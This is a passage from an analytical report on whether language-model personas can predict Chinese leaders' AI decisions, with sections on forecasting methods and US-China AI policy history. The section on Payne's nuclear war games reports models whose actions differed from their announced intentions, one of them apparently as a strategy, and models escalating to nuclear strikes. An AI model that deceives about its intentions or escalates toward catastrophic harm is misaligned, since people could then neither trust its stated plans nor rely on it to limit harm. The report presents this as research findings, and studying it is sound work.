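Some persona instructions have little or no effect on a model's choices. Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models simulate teams playing their war game, and told them that every player was a "strict pacifist" in some runs and an "aggressive sociopath" in others. The teams' choices did not differ significantly. The newest of the three models was GPT-4o, and later models may follow such instructions better, but an analyst should check that a model acts on a persona's subtler traits before relying on them.

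The choice of underlying model also matters. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that most of the language models it examined leaned significantly left, while Yi-34B, a Chinese model, leaned substantially right when it simulated the 2020 American election.

The way a question is asked can also change a model's answer. In *Geopolitical alignment*, an Oxford study, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to score two mundane but useful policies from 0 to 100. The policies were a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. For each policy, the prompt changed only the foreign power that supported it, which was the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. Chupilkin ran each combination ten times, then repeated the experiment and asked for a short justification with each score.

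| Model | US support, score only | Chinese support, score only | US support, with reasons | Chinese support, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 66.6 | 82.2 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 54.5 | 72.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 49.9 | 85.0 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 84.8 | 74.8 | 61.5 |

Three of the models rated a policy much lower when China supported it. DeepSeek's model did so only when it had to give reasons, and those reasons concerned trust and data sharing. An analyst who asks a persona to explain its answer, to make it more transparent, may therefore change the answer.

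Some of this distrust may be reasonable, because who backs a policy can affect whether it works, but nobody asked the models to consider that. The experiment did not use personas, so it does not show that a simulated Chinese official would distrust China. The more immediate risk is that an analyst will use one of these models to assess a Chinese proposal on AI safety and mistake the result for a judgement of the proposal alone.

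An older benchmark found a different bias. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios about subjects such as escalation and alliances, then swapped different countries into them to produce 66,473 questions. All seven models they tested had some country-specific biases, and often recommended milder actions to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. A simulated China might therefore look calmer than a simulated America in the same position. Newer models have replaced all seven, so the bias may have shrunk or reversed. Changing only the country's name and seeing whether the answer changes is still a good check on any persona.

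Finally, the analyst asks each question many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Repetition removes much of the random variation but does not reduce the model's bias. If the simulated vice premier rejects a slowdown in 90 runs out of 100, the simulated one will probably reject it on the next run too, but the real vice premier's chance of rejecting it could still be 30 per cent.

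### Sounding right and matching averages

People who say that a persona "works" may mean that it sounds like the person, gives the same average answers as some group, or predicts a named leader's decisions. A persona can do one of these well and another badly.

*Toward a digital twin of US Congress*, a 2025 paper, gave language models the tweets of serving members. According to Garely, the models could then write tweets that were "largely indistinguishable" from the members' own. This is an achievement, but it doesn't show that the models can predict votes, because a good press secretary can also write such tweets without knowing how the member will vote.

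In the war game, by contrast, the simulated teams' discussions were unrealistic, but their choices overlapped considerably with those of the human experts. The simulated players made short statements and almost never disagreed, even when instructed to argue. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as people did. The more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for only 10 and 9 actions, respectively.

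Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested the second claim directly for China. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires about moral values, 20 times in each condition. In some conditions the questions were in Chinese, or the instructions told the model that it was Chinese. They compared the models' answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American people on one questionnaire, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people on the other, which was part of the World Values Survey.

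Haslett and colleagues found that all 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the models were about 0.30 closer to Americans, on a similarity scale where 1 means an identical pattern of answers. Matching the persona to the respondents' nationality raised similarity by only about 0.04, and matching the language raised it by about the same amount. The models' country of origin also made little difference, so an analyst can't get a Chinese point of view simply by switching from Claude to DeepSeek.

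The result is limited partly because one of the questionnaires does not clearly distinguish the two nationalities. The average Chinese answers to it were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. The other questionnaire asked about matters such as divorce, homosexuality and corporal punishment, and a model could misjudge Chinese people's views on all of these and still predict their views on chips correctly. Even a model that matched the Chinese public perfectly would not necessarily resemble the Politburo, whose members are not representative of the public.

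Personas do better at predicting how a change in the situation will affect a group. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to repeat three of other researchers' foreign-policy experiments on people. The experiments tested whether people take more risks when a choice is about losses, whether they see hostile intent in an incident that kills someone, and whether they rate a proposal lower because an adversary made it. Some participants decided alone, some deliberated as equals and some advised a leader. The study based each persona on a person's survey answers about their background, attitudes and personality.

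The simulation gave the right result in all three experiments on individuals, including finding no clear effect in the one on an adversary's proposal. In groups, its effect went in the same direction as the human one in five of six comparisons. The exception was how leaders with advisers treated an adversary's proposal, which is the comparison most relevant to whether Chinese leaders would dismiss an American offer because it was American. The human result in that comparison was too uncertain to establish a direction.

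The personas did not show which people would respond most. Zhu and colleagues looked at 108 combinations of an effect and a personal trait, such as whether some trait made people more sensitive to losses. In 91 of them, neither the people nor the simulation showed a significant effect. The simulation missed all six significant effects found in the people and showed eleven that the people did not. Predicting how a particular official will respond depends on the kind of individual difference that the simulation missed.

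Zhu and colleagues also tried adding simulated answers to a small human sample, as an analyst with only a few Chinese interviewees might want to do. With a quarter of the human data, the best way of adding them barely reduced the average error, from 0.086 to 0.085. When the human sample overrepresented certain kinds of people, adding simulated answers worsened the estimate more often than it improved it.

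### Choosing moves in a crisis

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students at American universities in four simulations, one about the United States, China and Taiwan. Groups of students played countries or organisations. Each round, they chose one economic, one security and one political action from lists of three to six options. The models received the same briefings and lists.

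The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent of the time in the second. Picking at random from three to six options would match the students' choice 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so by the second round the models did about as well as chance.

The comparison may be a little unfair to the models. The students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, while the published prompt requires both rounds' decisions in a single answer. It also gives the model the role of a think-tank analyst making decisions for all the countries, so the study did not really test a persona of a Chinese official. The study had no Chinese officials to compare with either, so even a model that agreed with the students every time would only have reproduced how students at American universities imagine China.

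In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) measured how well models predict one another. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne gave each action a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the numbers.

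| Model | Average error of its forecasts, in games without a deadline | Overall tendency | Average error when it underestimated its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 points too high | 172 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 points too low | 135 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 points too high | 179 |

For comparison, the gap between starting to use tactical nuclear weapons (450) and threatening a strategic strike (850) was 400 points. The forecasts were therefore fairly good on average, but they could fail badly when a rival changed its behaviour. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply as time ran out and won 75 per cent. On the last turn of one such game, Gemini forecast a conventional mobilisation because GPT-5.2 had so often threatened more than it did, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear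 campaign. Israeli analysts made a similar mistake in 1973.

A rule that simulated accidents turned that campaign into all-out nuclear war and caused GPT-5.2's only other all-out strike, whereas Gemini launched one deliberately.

Payne also found what he calls projection, which is close to mirror imaging. Claude often did more than it had announced, apparently as a strategy, but in its written assessment GPT-5.2 blamed poor self-control. Payne argues that GPT-5.2 assumed its rival shared its preference for consistency. Such written reasoning may not reveal what produced a forecast, so this is weaker evidence than the forecast errors. Still, replacing an American player with a language model does not guarantee that mirror imaging will end.

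### Tests against real decisions

The best evidence on the third claim comes from legislatures. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) used personas to predict how members voted. Its weighted F1 score was 0.793, according to the review in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026). The researchers who simulated members of Congress also used their models to predict votes and estimate who might break with their party.

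These results are encouraging, but legislators are unusually easy to predict. They vote in public hundreds of times on questions with two or three possible answers, and most usually vote with their party, so someone who knew only each member's party would predict many of the votes correctly. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* also warns that such simulations are unstable and sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

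In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) say that researchers rarely check simulations of governance and diplomacy against what happened. They assembled 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses, and gave their models only evidence from before each decision. A small model with extra training on such cases scored 0.62 for identifying which groups a policy affects and 0.85 for whether it helps or harms them. Much larger models without that training did clearly worse. These scores measure how well a model predicts a policy's effects as experts describe them, not how well it predicts whether Xi Jinping will approve the policy.

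*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes WarAgent, a project that used language-model agents to simulate both world wars. Any model trained on books and websites has learned how those wars went, so a simulation that closely matches history might only be reproducing what was in the training data. Restricting the evidence in the prompt does not remove this knowledge.

Nobody seems to have published a test comparing what a model predicted while playing a named foreign leader with what that leader actually decided. To run a fair test for China, researchers would need a model whose training ended before Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. They would give it only documents from before that decision and ask what Beijing would do. They would then need to test many more decisions, because a persona that always predicted caution would get that one right by luck. The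 CIA could have run such tests in secret. Until somebody publishes one, a virtual Xi's answer about an AI slowdown should count for very little as a forecast.

### The case for simulating anyway

Even if all of this is true, simulation may still be useful because it could suggest possibilities that officials would have missed. Human war games are expensive and infrequent. Lamparth and colleagues advise against relying on language models for military decisions, but say that states could use the models to test a wider range of deterrence approaches and ways to avoid accidental escalation. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulation to choose which experiments to run on people.

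An American team drafting an offer of a mutual slowdown could write 50 versions and have a language model respond to each as two Chinese leaders, one who wants AGI first and one who cares mainly about diffusion. Both might reject 49 versions for obvious reasons, while the second accepts the one that lets Chinese companies keep buying chips for factories and hospitals. The team should not conclude that Beijing would accept it, but could ask Chinese specialists about that condition or raise it at an unofficial dialogue. The simulation would cost little, so even one good question would justify it, provided that somebody then investigates the question.

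That seems right, although the models may widen the options less than their defenders hope. In Payne's 21 games, no model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. Real leaders do sometimes concede, as Khrushchev did when he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. By contrast, the models that Solopova and colleagues tested explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation and used little adversarial reasoning. A team that relied on either simulation would miss a class of Chinese responses, so it should also ask people who know China well to write down what they think Beijing might do before they see the model's output.

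## Combining the evidence and testing predictions

Most of the evidence about what China's leaders want from AI fits more than one theory, and different pieces favour different theories. Analysts can use Bayes' rule to combine this evidence into one judgement. The rule can't make weak evidence strong, but it requires analysts to state assumptions they might otherwise leave vague.

### A worked example

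An analyst applies Bayes' rule in four steps.

1. Give each hypothesis a starting probability, called a *prior*.
2. Estimate how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. This number is the *likelihood*.
3. Multiply each prior by its likelihood.
4. Divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the analyst is choosing among three hypotheses about the leadership. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

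- **Race:** the leaders are trying to reach AGI first (prior 0.2).
- **Diffusion:** they mainly want to spread AI through the economy (0.5).
- **Blocked:** they would try to reach AGI first, but they lack the chips (0.3).

Outsiders have seen no central programme to build AGI. Leaders who were racing would probably have started one that somebody noticed, so the analyst puts the chance of seeing no programme at 0.3 under Race, compared with 0.9 under Diffusion and 0.8 under Blocked. Multiplying these by the scenarios' prior probabilities gives 0.06, 0.45 and 0.24. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.75, gives updated probabilities of 0.08, 0.60 and 0.32.

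Then *Qiushi* publishes its warning about an intelligence explosion. The analyst thinks a Party journal would be more likely to discuss the subject if the leaders wanted AGI, and chooses likelihoods of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5.

| Hypothesis | Prior | After seeing no central programme | After the *Qiushi* warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.125 |
| Diffusion | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| Blocked | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

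Blocked ends up ahead because it fits both pieces of evidence fairly well, while each of the others fits one of them badly.

The last column implies an 87.5 per cent chance that China's leaders are not racing to AGI and a 62.5 per cent chance that they would like to get there first. Both can be true because, under Blocked, leaders want to race but lack the chips. A policymaker therefore needs both figures to judge whether selling China more chips is safe. Most of those chips would go to factories and hospitals under Diffusion, but under Blocked the sales could start the race that the shortage had prevented. Blocked leaders might also sign an agreement to slow down while they were behind and drop it once they had enough chips, so its inspections would have to keep working after the shortage ended.

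The result is sensitive to the analyst's estimates. Leaders interested only in diffusion might still worry about losing control of AI, or want to look responsible just before a summit. If the analyst therefore raises the likelihood of the *Qiushi* warning under Diffusion from 0.2 to 0.4, Diffusion becomes the most probable again at 0.55, and Blocked falls to 0.36. If the analyst instead decides that a racing government would hide its programme well, and raises the chance of seeing nothing under Race from 0.3 to 0.8, the final probability of Race more than doubles to 0.28.

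The prior for Blocked is also debatable. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's 2025 debate pointed out that China had added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. Chinese owners had spread them across small clusters and left many underused, so the Skeptic thought China lacked belief in AGI rather than chips. The hypotheses may also overlap. Brookings attributes the direction of Chinese AI to both industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus. A leader could also care mostly about diffusion but become more ambitious if chips were plentiful.

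So nobody should quote the 50 per cent as a finding. The calculation is more useful for showing where analysts disagree. Two analysts who reach different answers may discover that they agree about China's goals in general but disagree about how a Party journal chooses its articles, which they can investigate.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihoods assumes that each piece of evidence is independent of the others. Suppose an analyst gives Race a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then hears five experts say that China's leaders are not racing. The analyst thinks each expert is twice as likely to say this if it is true. If the experts reached their views independently, the odds would fall by a factor of 32, to 1 to 128, or 0.8 per cent. If all five relied on the same official account of one Politburo session, their statements would count as one piece of evidence,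 and the odds would fall only to 1 to 8, or 11 per cent.

Experts' views are usually only partly independent, because they share the main texts but have their own contacts. It makes sense to ask each expert what would have changed their mind, and to trace the answers back to their sources. A language model playing Xi Jinping should not count as another expert, since it was trained on much the same texts.

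Evidence from different places can overlap. If China had a secret AGI programme, officials would keep it out of both the budget and their speeches. Once an analyst has allowed for the missing budget line, the lack of any mention in speeches adds almost no evidence, because the probability that speeches don't mention a programme, given that the budget doesn't list one, is close to 1 under every hypothesis.

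Software can help keep track of such links. *Individuals vs. BARD* describes a system, funded by the US intelligence community's research agency, in which groups build causal Bayesian networks. These are maps of what influences what, and how strongly. On such a map, five articles based on one speech would all lead back to that speech.

### Testing the methods that analysts use

Intelligence agencies more often teach a simpler method, the *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), which is meant to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favourite theory. The CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) devotes a chapter to it.

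1. Draw a table with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows.
2. In each cell, rate how consistent the evidence is with the hypothesis, from −2 to 2.
3. Remove evidence that does not help to distinguish the hypotheses.
4. Add up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
5. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few items, and list future events that would change it.

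In the Chinese example, an analyst might score the missing programme −1 under Race and the *Qiushi* warning −1 under Diffusion. Blocked would have no negative marks, so it would rank first, as it did under Bayes' rule. But Race and Diffusion would tie at −1, although Diffusion was three times as likely as Race in the earlier calculation. ACH doesn't use priors or count how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis.

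Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. They trained a randomly chosen half in ACH and let the other half work as they liked. All the analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, such as his language and whether he had a job, and how common each fact was in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the man had a 46 per cent chance of belonging to the most likely tribe. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, analysed the probabilities the same analysts gave.

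| | Trained in ACH | Free to choose a method |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the likeliest tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Correlation between ratings of each fact's usefulness and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |

The ACH group was much better at recognising which facts were useful, but no better at reaching the right answer. It seems to have lost this advantage when combining the facts, partly because it ignored population shares, which were the priors in this problem. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only negative ratings, so the experiment tested ACH as people use it in practice. With 25 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

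Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That is plausible for weighing evidence, but the experiment supplied all four hypotheses, so it could not show whether ACH makes analysts think of hypotheses they would have missed. An analyst who had thought of only Race and Diffusion might gain a good deal from a method that led them to consider Blocked.

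Simple arithmetic did improve the answers. If an analyst's probabilities were 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2 instead of 1, Mandel and colleagues subtracted 0.05 from each. This correction cut the average error by 35 per cent. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 per cent, and most of the gain from averaging came from the first few people. An office with three China analysts could do this in a few minutes, if they wrote down their numbers before talking to each other. Averaging would not remove a mistake that all three had taken from the same source.

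Governments also use *red teams*, which take the devil's advocate role that Jervis recommended or reason as an adversary would. A red team could be told to make the best case that China is racing in secret. According to Mandel and colleagues, intelligence agencies have adopted most techniques of this kind because they look sensible, with little effort to test them. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) suggests that some standard practices may even make analysis worse. One risk is overcorrection, since a team that pushes against a bias analysts do not have may push them into error. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* notes that experiments on ACH found little confirmation bias in British analysts to begin with.

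### How accurate forecasters are

A better test of analysts is whether events turn out as they predict. The best-known attempt to measure this was a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community's research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams made forecasts on hundreds of questions with definite answers. One example, cited in *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*, was whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before 10 May 2014. The psychologist Philip Tetlock helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which collected forecasts from volunteers around the world. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that the team found several ways to make those forecasts more accurate.

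The organisers used the *Brier score*, which squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that Beijing will still limit imports of H200 chips at the end of 2027. If it does, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it does not, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent always gets 0.25. (Some contests add the squares for both outcomes, which doubles all these numbers.)

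Forecasters get better (lower) scores on average when they state their uncertainty accurately. If the true chance of an event is 70 per cent, a forecaster who says 70 per cent will average 0.21, while one who says 100 per cent will average 0.30. As with tests of simulated leaders, one good score may be luck.

Professional analysts can do well by such measures. In a 2014 study of strategic forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that the analysts were good at forecasting but *underconfident*, meaning that events they called likely happened even more often than their numbers implied. Mandel and Barnes could remove much of this bias afterwards by moving the forecasts closer to 0 or 100 per cent. That correction is safe only for analysts with a long forecasting record, and nobody has published such a record for forecasts of Chinese decisions on AI.

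Public commentators may forecast less accurately than intelligence analysts because nobody checks their predictions. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* looked at 40 technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* had called breakthroughs, and found that only four had passed $10 billion in sales. The paper rated these forecasts much less accurate than strategic intelligence forecasts, and suggested lack of accountability as one reason. The comparison is loose, because predicting a market is different from predicting a government.

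Forecasting skill in one subject may not carry over to another. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Forecasting what China's leaders will do about AGI requires knowledge of both Chinese politics and AI. A China specialist who expects slow AI progress may be right about how the Politburo works and still be surprised by its decisions, because it will be responding to more advanced technology than the specialist expected.

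### Scoring "AI 2027" on China

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) made unusually specific predictions about China. In the chapter "China Wakes Up", set in mid-2026, the Party is "starting to feel the AGI". Xi, who had distrusted software companies, commits fully to an AI push and begins to nationalise research. The best researchers gradually join a collective led by "DeepCent", a fictional company. The government builds a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends it most of the country's new chips.

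| Prediction for mid-2026 | Public evidence by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| China's best company is about six months behind the best American models | Estimates range from three months to "several months or more" | Roughly right |
| The state begins to nationalise AI research | It owns part of DeepSeek, but companies still compete | Wrong so far |
| Over 80 per cent of new chips go to a secure zone at Tianwan | No sign of the zone | Almost certainly wrong |
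| Chinese spies plan to steal an American model | Outsiders could not see such a plan | Impossible to score |
| The Party starts "to feel the AGI" | Depends on what this means | Impossible to score |

The zone is easier to rule out than a secret research group would be, because in the scenario it already has enough power for the world's largest cluster, and satellites can find a site like that. Open releases also count against nationalisation. Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, celebrate the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which anyone can download. A government gathering its best algorithms into one guarded compound would be unlikely to have encouraged such a release.

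Whether the prediction about waking up was right depends on what "waking up" means. If it means that leaders pay attention to very powerful AI, the prediction looks fairly good. Xi raised the subject in his July speech, and in September he and Trump agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). *Qiushi*'s warning followed, a few months after the prediction's deadline.

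There is no public evidence that China is reorganising the country to reach AGI first. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) found officials "laser-focused" on spreading AI through the economy in ways they can monitor and steer. On 3 November the state planning commission promised to deepen and expand AI+ through 2030, according to People's Daily's *中国、AIの発展速度と応用規模で世界をリード* (2026). The term "AGI" may also be too loose, since jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

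The prediction's deadline is also uncertain. The scenario has China waking up in mid-2026, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the forecasters, has it waking up in early 2027, at around the same time as the US government. If the later date is used, the prediction is not yet due.

Nobody can calculate a Brier score either, because Kokotajlo and colleagues gave no probability for nationalisation. They were aiming for predictive accuracy, but they described only one of many possible futures. If they thought nationalisation was 70 per cent likely by now, they would score 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by guessing 50 per cent. If they thought it was 20 per cent likely and included it because a scenario has to follow one version of events, they would get a good score of 0.04.

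AI Futures Project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), does not settle the matter because it covered only 2025, before China "wakes up" in the scenario. It found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. Outsiders at FutureSearch, who had found the scenario far-fetched, wrote after a year that many of its predictions seemed close to reality. These assessments are a good reason to take AI Futures Project seriously on technology, but its record on Chinese politics is much shorter and, so far, poor on the boldest claims.

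### Scoring other claims about China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that openly downloadable models would fade. A comment on another evaluation, *How did Leo do*, puts DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open models only about three to six months behind the frontier. This matters for the essay's argument about China because an American lead is worth less if rivals can download models that are nearly as good. Readers dispute the verdict, but the scorecard sets out in advance what evidence would reverse each grade, which gives them a way to settle the dispute.

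Confident claims on the other side have also held up unevenly. ChinaTalk's Skeptic said in early 2025 that nobody in the leadership's compound was "feeling the AGI". That claim has no date or test, so it is as hard to score as the opposite claim in *AI 2027*. As part of the evidence, the Skeptic noted that no major Chinese AI start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, apart from DeepSeek, whose value was unknown, and that no investor was making a big bet on AGI. DeepSeek's 2026 funding round has since made that evidence out of date.

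ChinaTalk's own conclusion was more careful and has held up better. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, but said that a radical centralisation of resources, together with a new tone in public statements, could signal a change. By December 2026 the tone had partly changed, but no such centralisation had happened. Readers who had taken the Skeptic's line as settled would have been surprised by *Qiushi*. With ChinaTalk's two signs in mind, they would have known to check next whether resources were being centralised.

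Forecasters can grade vague predictions generously even when they mean to be strict. The State of AI Report (2026) graded ten of its predictions from the previous year as two hits, three misses and five "partials". A prediction that can be half true is less useful to an official choosing a policy.

### Writing a prediction that can fail

Nobody will announce which of the three hypotheses was correct, so analysts have to test them using events that are more likely under some hypotheses than others. For example, they could ask forecasters, "By 31 December 2027, will the Chinese government announce that at least three of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu must pool computing power to train one model?" The question specifies the companies, the action, the deadline and who has to announce it. A secret order would count as a "no", which is a limitation, but forecasters would know that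 when they answered.

The analyst from the worked example could put the chance of such an announcement at 40 per cent under Race, 2 per cent under Diffusion and 10 per cent under Blocked. Weighted by the final probabilities, the forecast is

0.125 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1075,

or about 11 per cent. If the announcement came, the probability of Race would jump from 12.5 to 47 per cent. If the deadline passed without one, it would slip to about 8 per cent. An analyst who answered 30 such questions about subsidies, chip imports and export rules would have a record that others could compare with a rival's, including the record of someone who was certain that China was racing.

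## How readings of the other side have shaped American and Chinese AI policy

American and Chinese officials have made major decisions about AI because of what they believed about the other country. Sometimes they put the belief on record, but more often outsiders infer it from the order of events. This is weaker evidence, because several possible causes can come before the same decision.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

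In March 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. In May 2017 it beat China's best player, Ke Jie, in Wuzhen, China. Chinese censors banned websites from streaming that match live.

Kania (2017) reports in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that the People's Liberation Army held high-level seminars on AlphaGo's first victory. She observes that a game had influenced the PLA, whereas armies usually learn from other countries' wars. Chinese strategists took the result as proof that AI could one day help to command forces. Some expected a battlefield "singularity", when combat would become too fast for human minds to follow.

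Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese officers mistook DeepMind's program for an achievement of the American state, though Kania does not say this. If the officers did believe it, they were at best premature. DeepMind was a London company with an American owner, and as late as 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, was urging technology companies to work with the military. The officers may have been mirror imaging, since their own government wanted civilian advances to serve the armed forces.

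In July 2017 the State Council published its plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. AlphaGo's victories, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee later called China's "Sputnik moment", may have made AI seem urgent to Chinese leaders. The timing fits, but the link is an inference, and they would probably have produced some kind of plan anyway. Kania's article, published a month before the plan, shows that China already had several national programmes involving AI, a national deep-learning laboratory headed by Baidu and a large new research project in preparation. The White House had also published its own AI research plan in October 2016.

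The American reaction to the plan is easier to document. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's release. The defence contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. A company's success at a board game may therefore have contributed to a Chinese state plan that Americans then cited as a reason for urgency.

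### The reasoning behind the chip controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department's stated reason was that China could use them for weapons and military planning.

Transformer traces the thinking back to the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt. In 2021 the commission warned that China's progress should concern all Americans and recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. WIRED credits a small group of officials with key work on the 2022 rules, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission. His role is fairly good evidence that the commission's reasoning reached the people who wrote the rules.

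It is harder to say how much concern about AGI motivated the controls. According to Transformer, it was part of the motive. Matheny had once researched existential risk at Oxford, but that is only indirect evidence of why he supported the controls. ChatGPT came out after the controls, and senior officials then became increasingly worried that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. By January 2025, Axios reporters found that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. Beliefs about AGI therefore probably explain the later tightening better than the original decision.

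This reasoning can hold even if China's leaders don't want AGI, because an official who thinks AGI would bring dominance has a reason to keep chips from any hostile government that might build it. But it depends on a prediction about how Beijing would respond, because the controls gain less time if they also push China to make its own chips faster.

The Trump administration also believed it was racing China, but it disagreed with its predecessor about what winning meant, and so it relaxed the earlier restrictions on chip sales. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who then led AI policy at the White House, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop substitutes. Washington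 then announced tighter restrictions in November 2026, so a Chinese analyst who had taken the earlier sales as evidence of a settled American view would have been wrong.

### DeepSeek as proof of everything

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, commentators in both countries treated it as confirmation of what they already thought.

Defense One's *To China, DeepSeek is more than an app* collects Chinese reactions to DeepSeek. Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, said American sanctions had failed to block China's progress. The newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* boasted that DeepSeek's model worked well without the most advanced Western hardware. Xu Bingjun, a researcher at a Beijing think-tank, predicted that the model would revolutionise battlefield intelligence. These accounts left out that DeepSeek had relied mainly on Nvidia's H800, which the American company designed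 to comply with the export rules, and probably on a stockpile of tens of thousands of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, acknowledged that a shortage of chips could hold the company back.

In the United States, Trump called R1 a "wakeup call", and a sell-off wiped more than $1 trillion from the value of AI companies. Sacks said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which he said had hamstrung American companies. Trump revoked the order on the day DeepSeek released R1, so the model can hardly have been the reason. Sacks was using the later surprise over R1 to defend a decision Trump had already made, and a historian who had only his statement could easily conclude that R1 led to the revocation.

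DeepSeek's R1 seems to have changed Chinese policy, since on Carnegie's account it led to tighter control of AI companies. The model could have such effects even if both sides misjudged it. Defense One similarly argues that what people in both countries believed about DeepSeek may matter as much as what it could do.

### The proposal for a Manhattan Project

In its 2024 report to Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission explicitly recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

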